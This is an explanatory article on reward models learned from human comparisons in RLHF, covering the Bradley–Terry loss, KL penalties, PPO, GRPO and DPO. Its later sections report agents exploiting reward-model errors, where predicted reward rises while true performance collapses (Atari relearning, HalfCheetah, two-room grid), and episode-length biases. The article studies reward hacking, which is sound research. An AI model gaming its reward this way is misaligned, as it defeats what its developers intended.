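# Learned reward models: why any reinforcement learning algorithm can use them, and how agents exploit their errors

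## How a reward is learned from human comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores behaviour. Developers train it on human judgements, usually about which of two things is better, and then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It had early successes in video games and simulated robotics, and became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Because the learning system receives only numbers from the reward model, developers can use the model with any reinforcement learning algorithm. For the same reason, when the model's scores are wrong, the system can earn high scores for behaviour that people would not approve of.

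### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number used to grade what just happened. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy can fix one action for each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) defines the more general case, in which the policy gives every available action a probability.

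*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy starts by switching the heater on and off at random. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more probable, until the policy is something like "on below 70, off otherwise". Unlike in supervised learning, where each training example comes with its answer, nobody supplies the correct action. The algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, usually giving later rewards slightly less weight.

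The thermostat's reward fits on one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which set the pattern for most later work, gives two harder examples, a robot that cleans a table and one that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would write "well scrambled" in those terms. A rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what the person wanted. People can demonstrate some tasks instead, but not all of them, such as steering a many-jointed machine that is nothing like a human body. Even then, they can often recognise good behaviour when they see it. Grading every action by hand is impractical because reinforcement learning algorithms may need thousands of hours of experience, so the human effort goes into training a model that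 does the grading. Others had tried this in simpler settings before 2017, and Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks.

### Acting, comparing, fitting

Their system contains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes that run side by side.

In one process, the policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase its total score from the reward model. In another, a person compares pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". A third process uses ordinary supervised learning to fit the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. The updated reward model is then used to score the policy, whose new behaviour supplies new clips.

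The raters had instructions to guide their judgments. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the instructions told them to look first at whether its centre moved to the right and, if the clips were about equal on that, at how high the centre was. Raters of Atari video games had to play the game themselves for five minutes beforehand. They were told to judge only what happened within the clip, regardless of how the agent had got into that situation.

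Reward models are trained on comparisons rather than numerical scores because Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips far more consistently than they score them. They also tested this choice without human raters, by training one reward model on comparisons and another on the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games. Clips also worked better than single frames, since a rater needs a moment just to understand the situation.

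The system trained several reward models (three, in most experiments) on different resamplings of the data and averaged their normalised outputs to get the reward. It asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. The paper calls this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

### From a preference to a score

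The step from "the left clip is better" to a number rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every item has a hidden score r, and that people choose between A and B with probabilities that depend on the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives the right-hand form, which depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 1 more than B, then e^−1 is about 0.37 and the predicted preference for A is 1/1.37, or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, using the difference between two players' Elo points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

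For video clips, r(A) is the sum of the reward model's scores for the time steps in clip A. A person makes one judgement about a second and a half of robot movement, which may be 60 time steps, and fitting the model divides the credit among those steps.

Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the predicted probabilities match what people chose. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

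loss = −[μ(A) ln P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) ln P(B preferred to A)]

Here μ is 1 for the clip the person chose and 0 for the other. If the person calls a tie, μ is ½ for each clip, and if the person can't tell, the system discards the pair. When the model scores clip A higher than clip B by 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. With a gap of 2, the losses are 0.13 and 2.13, so a more confident prediction lowers the loss a little when it is right and raises it much more when it is wrong. If 73 out of 100 people choose A, the total loss is smallest at a gap of about 1, so the size of the gap reflects how reliably people agree about the pair.

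Real raters also make mistakes, even when the right answer is obvious. Under the plain formula, one mistake on a pair whose scores differ by 10 adds about 10 to the loss, enough to distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This caps every predicted preference at 95%, so a single mistake can add no more than about 3 to the loss.

### Prompts and responses

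With language models the pieces change and the mathematics does not. The state is a prompt, the action is a complete response, and the policy is the language model itself, which gives each possible response a probability. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, take an example from a public collection of human feedback. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that, as of its last update, it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred the longer answer. Writing x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for this pair is

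loss = −ln P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = ln(1 + e^(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)))

which is the cross-entropy loss again, without the ties. The reward model is usually a language model too. Its developers remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place one that gives a single number for the prompt and response together. That number covers the whole response, and in the standard arrangement the episode ends there, since the response has no influence on which prompt comes next.

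*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the procedure as three steps that developers can repeat. People compare pairs of summaries of a Reddit post, a reward model learns to predict the log odds that a summary is the better one, and reinforcement learning optimises the policy against that output. (A score difference of 1 means odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which is the 73% from before.) Developers normally fine-tune the language model on good responses written for the purpose before these steps. They then use comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single correct answer.

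### What comparisons leave open

Since the formula uses only differences between scores, comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Scores of 3 and 2 predict a 73% preference, and so do scores of 103 and 102. With language models, people compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the scores of all responses to one prompt and subtracting 8 from those for another changes no predicted preference. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Christiano and colleagues handled this by shifting and rescaling the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

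Adding a constant to the reward of every time step leaves the predicted preferences unchanged only if the two clips being compared have the same number of steps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that comparisons between clips of any length, including a single step against an empty clip, would determine the reward of every possible step exactly, including this constant. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

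Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. This is harmless when choosing among responses to a prompt, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change their ranking. It would matter for an agent that can end its own episode, because a positive constant added at each step gives the agent an incentive to continue, and a negative one gives it an incentive to stop. The 2017 experiments avoided this problem by removing all variable-length episodes, though they were removed for a different reason, which was that the moment an episode ends reveals information about the task.

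The sizes of the differences in reward are less reliable than the formula suggests. Skalse and colleagues show that they can be recovered only because the raters are noisy. A rater who never erred would reveal the order of the options but not the distances between them. If everybody always prefers A to B, for example, a gap of 3 and a gap of 30 fit the comparisons equally well. The learned distances therefore depend on an assumption about how people make mistakes, which real people are unlikely to meet exactly. The distances matter when outcomes are uncertain, because order alone can't determine whether a safe, middling result is better than a gamble between a good and a bad one.

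### Predicted reward and true reward

The predicted reward, also called the proxy reward, is the score that the reward model gives a behaviour. The true reward is the score that the behaviour deserves by the standard the reward model was meant to learn. The learning algorithm uses only the predicted reward.

Reward models are usually used when nobody can compute the true reward, which means the trained agent can't be scored by the true reward either. The 2017 experiments used tasks that already had a written reward, which the experimenters hid from the agent. In the Atari games, they also blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score. Afterwards they could use the true reward to measure how well an agent trained on predicted reward performed.

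The method did well with little feedback by the standards of the time. In eight simulated robotics tasks, it nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward after 700 comparisons. Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as those of a program that answered from the true reward. In one task they were more useful, because the instructions told raters to favour a robot that stood upright. The human results come from one run per task, so small differences deserve little weight. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents learned substantially in most games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some, but they never got past the first level in Qbert. Each comparison used two clips of 25 time steps, so the raters judged 275,000 steps, about half a per cent of the 50 million in a training run; the paper's own figure is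 "less than 1%". A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no written reward, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

Language models have since used many more comparisons. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used comparison data for 33,000 prompts, and Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million pairs.

### The reference policy and the distance from it

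A thermostat's policy starts from nothing. A language model's policy starts from a model that already writes well, and developers want to keep most of that. The policy from which optimisation starts, and against which they measure its movement, is the reference policy, typically the fine-tuned model from before the reinforcement learning. The usual measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref it is

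KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

with the sum running over all possible responses y. The unit is the nat, which is what natural logarithms give.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each 50% of the time, and training moves the policy to 90% A and 10% B. The divergence from the reference policy is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16, or 0.37 nats. If the policy always gave A, the divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence can be larger when the reference policy rarely gave the response that the new policy prefers. If the reference policy gave a response once in a thousand times, a policy that always gives it has a divergence of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. Unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence depends on direction, so moving from 90/10 back to 50/50 gives 0.51 nats.

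Most language-model training subtracts this movement from the reward, so that the algorithm maximises

average predicted reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where developers choose the number β. In the two-response example, let A score 1 more than B. Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 raises the average predicted reward by 0.4 and costs 0.37β, so the move pays for itself as long as β is below about 1.1. A larger β holds the policy near its starting point, and a smaller one lets it go further after predicted reward.

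The reward model may or may not change while the policy trains. In the 2017 system it did, because people went on comparing clips as the policy learned, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that in general they have to. In the basic language-model recipe, people make the comparisons first, and the policy then trains against a frozen reward model, which receives no further feedback during that training. A frozen model scores every new response with the same parameters, even if the response barely resembles anything that people compared.

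## Why any reinforcement learning algorithm can use a learned reward

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs one number for each behaviour the agent tries. In an Atari game, that number normally comes from the score. A reward model supplies the same kind of number, and Lambert describes it as playing the part of the environment that returns rewards. The algorithm's update rule doesn't depend on where the number came from, so the rest of the training program can stay the same.

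Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that once the reward model has computed the rewards, what remains is a traditional reinforcement learning problem, which any algorithm appropriate for the domain can solve. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the simulated robots, both of which other researchers had developed for ordinary rewards. They kept the settings already known to work, adjusting only the bonus in TRPO that encourages the policy to keep trying varied actions.

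### How the number enters the algorithm

Most algorithms that developers pair with reward models are policy-gradient methods. They try to increase the average reward, which for a single prompt is

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

with the sum running over all possible responses y. Only π contains the policy's parameters, so the gradient of J, the direction in which to move those parameters to raise J fastest, is Σ r(y) ∇π(y). Since ∇ln π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y), the gradient can also take the form

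∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ln π(y)

This is an average over the policy's responses, so the algorithm can estimate it by sampling responses, multiplying each one's score by ∇ln π(y), the direction that makes that response more likely, and averaging the results. The reward is only a multiplier, so the algorithm doesn't need its derivative. In a task with many steps, the probability of an episode also depends on how the environment reacts to each action. The probabilities of those reactions don't depend on the policy's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient too.

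This is convenient for games and close to essential for text. A reward model is a neural network, so its score can in principle be differentiated with respect to its input. But a response is a string of separate words, and one word can't be changed gradually into another, as following a derivative would require. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason developers typically use reinforcement learning to train a language model on a learned reward.

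The other large family of algorithms, which includes Q-learning, estimates how much total reward will follow from each action and prefers the action with the highest estimate. After every action, it moves that action's estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state. This update adds the reward instead of multiplying by it, and the reward can again come from any source.

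Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) make the same claim outside language models. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, they study agents that receive corrupted rewards, for instance from a faulty sensor. Their system learns to predict the reward from the state, the action and the next state, and passes its prediction to the learning algorithm in place of the reward received. They describe it as compatible with any reinforcement learning algorithm. It achieved the highest return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 test settings. The best rival method did so in 11.

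Compatibility here means that the algorithm will run and increase the predicted reward. An agent may still fail to learn the task, and a reward that trained one agent sometimes fails to train another.

### Separating what to achieve from how to achieve it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, builds a general approach on this separation. The reward model learns what the user wants, and the policy learns how to achieve it.

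Developers can replace the agent with a more capable one without changing the rest of the system, so they benefit from other people's progress in reinforcement learning. The same agenda warns that a higher-performing agent is more likely to produce surprising, unintended behaviour, although it may also be better at avoiding unsafe states.

Developers can also check the reward model and the policy separately. Suppose a cleaning robot leaves the table dirty. If the reward model gives clean tables high scores, the policy has not learned well enough, and more training may help. If it gives dirty tables high scores, more training will make the robot's behaviour worse, and the developers need better feedback. Leike and colleagues also argue that someone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. The thermostat's one-line reward is easy to understand, but understanding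 a reward function that is a neural network is itself a research problem.

The separation also saves human effort, since people need to judge only a sample of what the agent does. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of comparisons further because the two costs were already similar.

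The agent also takes over credit assignment, which is working out which past actions led to an outcome. A person who gives feedback to a reward model only has to recognise a good result, such as a won game of Go, and the reinforcement learning algorithm finds the actions that lead there. To demonstrate good moves instead, the person would have to know which moves win games. An agent trained on a reward model can therefore become better at a task than the person who judged its results.

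The argument assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this is false for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as giving one. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because evaluating an explanation is usually easier than producing one. People who know something about how to succeed can also use that knowledge when they judge. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random has trouble passing other cars. The raters tended to favour any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their comparisons outperformed one trained with a standard algorithm on the game's own reward.

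### Three responses and two ways to choose

A small example shows how different methods use the same scores. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

One method is to maximise the average predicted reward minus β times the KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues, following earlier work, give the exact solution:

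π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the three responses' probabilities are proportional to e^0, e^1 and e^2, which are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

Another method, best-of-n, samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. It never changes the policy's parameters, so it isn't reinforcement learning, but it uses the reward model in the same way. With three equally likely responses and n = 2, the lowest-scoring response is kept only if both draws produce it, which has a probability of 1/9, or 0.11. The probability that neither draw produces the top response is 4/9, so the middle response has a probability of 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9, or 0.33, and the top one has the remaining 5/9, or 0.56. *Theoretical guarantees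 on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the probabilities for any n in the same way, by sorting the responses from worst to best and assuming that no two have the same score.

| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Average predicted reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |
| KL-regularised, β = 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.27 |
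| Best-of-2 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.44 | 0.16 |

Both methods move probability from the lowest-scoring response to the highest-scoring one. Setting β to 0.5 raises the top response's probability further, to 0.87, and best-of-10 raises it to 0.98. The calculations use only the scores, so both methods would still favour the third response even if people would judge it to be the worst.

### The algorithms in use with language models

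The exact solution is impractical to compute for a real language model because Z is a sum over every possible response, so developers approximate the solution by sampling. Liu and colleagues describe proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as one of the most widely adopted algorithms for this. PPO became dominant in early large-scale RLHF because it could use learned rewards while limiting how far the policy drifts.

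PPO multiplies ∇ln π by an advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. A second network, the value function, provides the expectation by predicting how much reward is still to come at each point in a response. PPO also limits each update. If the limit is 20% and a word had a probability of 10% when the policy produced it, PPO removes the incentive to make that word more likely once its probability reaches 12%. This limit applies to the policy's probabilities, so it works the same way however the reward was computed.

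REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, and its variant REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) need no value function. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes both as depending only on observed rewards. RLOO samples several responses to the same prompt and adjusts each score by subtracting the average of the other scores. If it samples each of the three responses from the example once, the top one gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, the middle one 1 − 1 = 0, and the lowest 0 − 1.5 = −1.5.

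Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1, 0 and 1. It keeps PPO's limit on each update but drops the value function, which saves the memory another large network would occupy.

Lambert compares these four with two newer algorithms, GSPO and CISPO, which differ mainly in how they correct for changes in the policy since it produced the responses. He writes that developers can pair all six with either a learned reward model or verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. GRPO does without the value function, but it still needs a score for each response, and Lambert names a standard reward model as one possible source. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*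 (2026) appears to disagree, because it lists a reward model as an input in its step-by-step description of RLOO but describes GRPO as not requiring one. That description fits the reasoning tasks on which GRPO became popular, where a check of the answer supplies the score, but GRPO can also use a reward model.

### Order, spacing and scale

These methods all accept the same numbers but use different features of them. Best-of-n uses only their order. Replacing the scores 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 1 and 10 changes nothing, because the same response still scores highest in every draw. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows more generally that no strictly increasing rescaling of the scores affects best-of-n.

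The scores do have to keep their order when they are stored. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) collected 960 scores per prompt and stored them in a low-precision number format. On average, only 6% to 40% of the stored values in a prompt's pool were distinct, depending on the configuration. Best-of-n has to break ties between equal scores arbitrarily, and the paper shows that ties can only lower the expected rank of the response it returns.

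GRPO uses the relative spacing of the scores within each group. Doubling scores of 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 2 and 4 also doubles their standard deviation, so the advantages remain −1, 0 and 1. Changing the scores to 0, 1 and 10 gives advantages of −0.67, −0.48 and 1.15, so the algorithm now discourages the middle response, which it previously neither encouraged nor discouraged.

Dividing by the standard deviation also turns scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 into −1, 0 and 1, so GRPO updates the policy just as strongly for a tiny difference as for a large one. With a learned reward, a difference of 0.01 may be only the reward model's error. Lambert discusses the same effect for right-or-wrong scoring, where prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong receive larger advantages. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which makes its advantages the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor.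 However, it gives less weight to prompts where only one or two responses succeed, and the policy may have the most to learn from those.

PPO with a KL penalty also depends on the scale. In the exact solution, the score appears only as r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. With β = 1, doubling scores of 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 2 and 4 changes the probabilities from 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 to 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. A value of β that suits one reward model may therefore be too small or too large for another, even if both rank all responses identically. Developers often rescale rewards or advantages to a mean of zero and a variance of one to keep training stable.

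Comparisons reveal the order of scores more reliably than the sizes of the differences between them. How much this matters depends on the algorithm, because those sizes affect the KL-regularised optimum but not which sample best-of-n selects.

### Adding a constant

Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the scores, but this rarely matters for a language model that receives one score per response. Best-of-n doesn't use the zero point, and RLOO and GRPO remove it by subtracting an average. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores doesn't change the optimum of the KL-regularised objective.

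Capping the length of responses, as developers usually do, can bring the problem back, because reward models give unpredictable scores to text that breaks off in the middle. Lambert recommends scoring only finished responses and giving the others a penalty. A fixed number works as a penalty only if it is lower than the usual scores. If the reward model scores ordinary responses around −5, for example, giving unfinished ones −1 rewards the policy for never finishing.

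The zero point of the reward matters when agents can affect the length of their episodes. The clearest evidence comes from adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert rather than the agent, and the agent's reward is a function of D. One common choice, −ln(1 − D), is always positive, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) shows that it acts as a survival bonus whatever the value of D. An agent whose steps look quite unlike the expert's (D = 0.1) still earns 0.105 per step, or 105 over 1,000 steps. An agent that the classifier can't tell from the expert (D = 0.5) earns 0.69 per step, but only 69 in total if its episode ends after 100 steps.

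Another common choice, ln D, is always negative, so it encourages the agent to end the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias, and argues that rewards that can take either sign avoid both. The 2018 paper, however, points out that ending the episode still earns exactly zero under such rewards, and that this leads to poor policies in tasks where staying alive is part of the goal.

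These biases can also make a learned reward look better than it is. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) compared reward functions on ten tasks. In five of them, episodes varied in length and longer ones went with better behaviour. On those five, the always-positive reward often did best and the always-negative one worst. The positive reward had a large advantage when the experimenters left out an explicit state for the time after an episode ends, a correction introduced by *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. Much of the agents' apparent skill at imitation therefore probably came from the bonus for prolonging the episode.

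### A reward that changes during training

The 2017 reward model kept changing while the policy trained, so the same behaviour could earn different scores at different times. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred algorithms that cope well with a changing reward, and chose policy-gradient methods because others had used them successfully on such problems.

Policy-gradient methods learn from behaviour that the policy has just produced, whereas deep Q-networks, a neural-network version of Q-learning, keep past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. If the buffer also stores rewards, some will have come from an older version of the reward model. Such an algorithm can still use a learned reward, but its developers must either rescore the old experience or accept that some of the rewards are out of date.

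Policy-gradient methods needed some adjustment too. TRPO keeps each new policy close to the last and relies on this to preserve enough variety in the agent's actions. That can fail when the reward is changing, so Christiano and colleagues adjusted the bonus for varied actions. In the Atari games, they also trained the reward model on clips of random play before reinforcement learning began, to lower the risk that the policy would learn something irreversible from an untrained model. They collected comparisons fastest at the start and halved the rate each time the number of steps doubled. A frozen reward model avoids these difficulties.

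### Fitting the policy directly to comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with the separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution of the KL-regularised problem and rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so Z cancels. In the three-response example, the optimised policy gives the top response a probability of 0.67 and the middle one 0.24, while the reference policy gives each 0.33. The logarithms of the ratios of optimised to reference probability are 0.69 and −0.31, and they differ by 1, the gap between the two scores. The two policies together therefore contain all the information about the reward that comparisons can provide.

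DPO puts this expression into the loss for fitting a reward model. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss becomes

loss = ln(1 + e^−(β ln(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β ln(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))))

Training adjusts the language model's own parameters to reduce this loss. It raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and adjusts most for the pairs that the model currently ranks most wrongly. It requires no reinforcement learning and no new responses. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents this as a way to avoid the difficulty of training a reliable reward model, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler implementation and more stable training. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

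DPO is simpler, but it loses the interchangeability that a separate reward model provides. A developer with a reward model can use it for best-of-n and later for PPO, train a larger policy on it, and score responses that nobody has compared. DPO fits the comparisons by training one particular policy, so training a different one means fitting them again. The developer could compute β ln(π/π_ref) for new responses and use it to train another policy, but the fitted model would then be serving as a separate reward model. DPO also doesn't remove the errors that come from learning a reward from limited comparisons. The reward is implicit in the policy, and overoptimisation still occurs.

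## When a reward that trained one agent fails to train another

Developers who keep a learned reward may want to reuse it with a better algorithm or a larger agent. A learned reward can still work when the algorithm changes. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, replaced the policy-gradient agent of the 2017 experiments with one based on deep Q-networks and reported comparable success. To keep the rewards up to date, they had the reward model rescore old experience each time the algorithm used it.

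Any algorithm can use the scores, but they are not equally accurate for every behaviour. A new agent may try things the first agent never did, and nobody has compared clips of those behaviours.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games. Each agent first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from a reward model, while new comparisons kept arriving. In most runs, a program with access to the game score made the comparisons, up to 6,800 per run. The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

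Although the new agents had a fully trained reward model from the start, they did not do significantly better than agents trained with continuing feedback in any of the nine games. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed, because the new agents had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. The published learning curves show only one run per game, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

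The Hero result is the most instructive of the three because a developer who checked the reward model on the first agent's play would have had little reason to distrust it. Ibarz and colleagues compared predicted reward with the game score on the play of successfully trained agents, and in Hero the two agreed well over stretches of 1,000 steps. Leike and colleagues describe the agreement as poor in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

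Continuing feedback had kept the first agents from exploiting errors in the reward model for long. When an agent started to exploit an error, clips of that behaviour appeared in the comparisons and were judged worse, so the updated reward model scored it lower. Performance still sometimes dropped for a while as predicted reward rose, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. The feedback had corrected errors that the first agents happened to find, but a new agent could find others.

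*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same mismatch for language models in statistical terms. Developers fit the reward model to responses from the reference policy, but its accuracy matters most on the responses that the optimised policy favours. In the earlier example with three equally likely responses and β = 1, an error on the top-scoring response counts about seven times as much after optimisation as an equal error on the lowest-scoring one.

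### A better first agent and a less useful reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of failure more systematically in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They use "relearning" to mean training a new policy from scratch on a frozen reward model that was learned alongside another policy.

Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot whose true reward favors forward speed and penalizes large control signals. A program made 2,000 comparisons in 50 rounds of 40, with random errors that followed the Bradley–Terry formula. The first agent trained between rounds. The experimenters varied its total training from 1 million to 8 million steps (20,000 to 160,000 per round) and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they learned a reward ten times and trained five new agents on each result, for a total of 50 relearning runs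 per setting.

With longer training, the first agent improved as measured by the true reward, while the new agents got worse. All of them used soft actor-critic with the same settings, so a change of algorithm can't explain the failure. The difference was that the new agents started with random movements and a reward model that no longer changed.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons used to fit the reward model could explain the failure. In an example data set from an 8-million-step run, nearly all the clips showed behaviour with a high true reward. A data set from a 1-million-step run covered the whole range from bad to good much more evenly. A reward model fitted mostly to good running may distinguish it from slightly better running but learn little about how to get from random movement to running at all. The first agent had already passed through that stage under earlier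 versions of the reward model.

This is a hypothesis, since the experiment changed the first agent's training and didn't vary the mix of clips separately. The effect also didn't appear in a simpler test, a 10-by-10 grid with a reward in one corner. New agents did slightly better there than the first ones, and training the first agent for longer didn't significantly harm the new agents. The learned reward did drift away from the true one after about 400,000 steps, by a standard measure of distance between reward functions, but the new agents still reached the corner. McKinney and colleagues think that in such a small world the first agent either finds the best route in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

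### Two rooms and five reward models

A larger grid shows more directly how predicted rewards can be wrong for unjudged behaviour. It has 20 by 20 cells, divided into an inside and an outside room by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earns its reward by staying inside. The first agents mostly stayed inside, so there were few clips of the outside room to compare. The data therefore hardly constrain the scores of the outside cells, and a neural network may score one of them higher than any inside cell. A new agent that maximises predicted reward will then go to that cell and stay there.

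With a single reward model, some new agents did substantially better than the first agent, and almost as many did substantially worse, with a true reward near zero. McKinney and colleagues then trained five reward models on different resamplings of the comparisons and used their average. With this averaged reward, every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor. Averaging made almost no difference to how well the first agents did, so measuring only those agents would not have shown the benefit.

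Suppose all five models give an inside cell a score of 10, and give one outside cell scores of 12, 1, −3, 2 and −2. An agent trained on the first model alone would prefer the outside cell. The five scores for that cell average 2, so an agent trained on their average would stay inside.

Averaging helps here because the models disagree about cells that nobody has judged. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a case in which it didn't help. A language-model agent learned from a process reward model, which scores individual steps of a task instead of only the result. Predicted reward kept rising after the success rate had peaked and begun to fall. The experimenters tried several reward models fitted to different parts of the data, but the scores from all of them rose during training, and averaging can't remove an error that every model makes.

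### Has the method learned a reward?

McKinney and colleagues argue that if a learned reward can't train a new agent, the method hasn't really learned a reward function. At most, they say, it is a way of learning a policy from comparisons, in which the reward model guides the training and has no further use. That may be enough for a developer who only needs the first agent in its training environment, but it isn't enough for one who hopes to train a more capable agent later.

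The HalfCheetah results with long training support this description, but other results fit it less well. Ibarz and colleagues report a collapse in only three of their nine games. In the two-room grid, some new agents did substantially better than the agent whose behaviour had supplied the comparisons, which would be very unlikely if the reward model had only recorded what that first agent did. The learned rewards in these experiments seem to contain information about the task, but only for the range of behaviour that the comparisons covered.

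Language models also have a better starting point than the HalfCheetah robot. A new robot policy starts with random movements, which may be nothing like the clips in the comparisons. A language model starts from a reference policy, often one whose responses resemble those that people compared. The reward model is therefore likely to be more accurate at the start of training than after the policy has moved away from the reference.

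Even so, the experiments weaken one claimed advantage of separating reward from policy, that developers can check each on its own. A well-behaved agent is poor evidence that its reward model is sound, since the best HalfCheetah agents came with the rewards that were least useful for training new agents. McKinney and colleagues want researchers to include relearning in their evaluations. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly argues that developers should evaluate process reward models by their effect on the policies trained on them.

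### Scoring states that exist only in a plan

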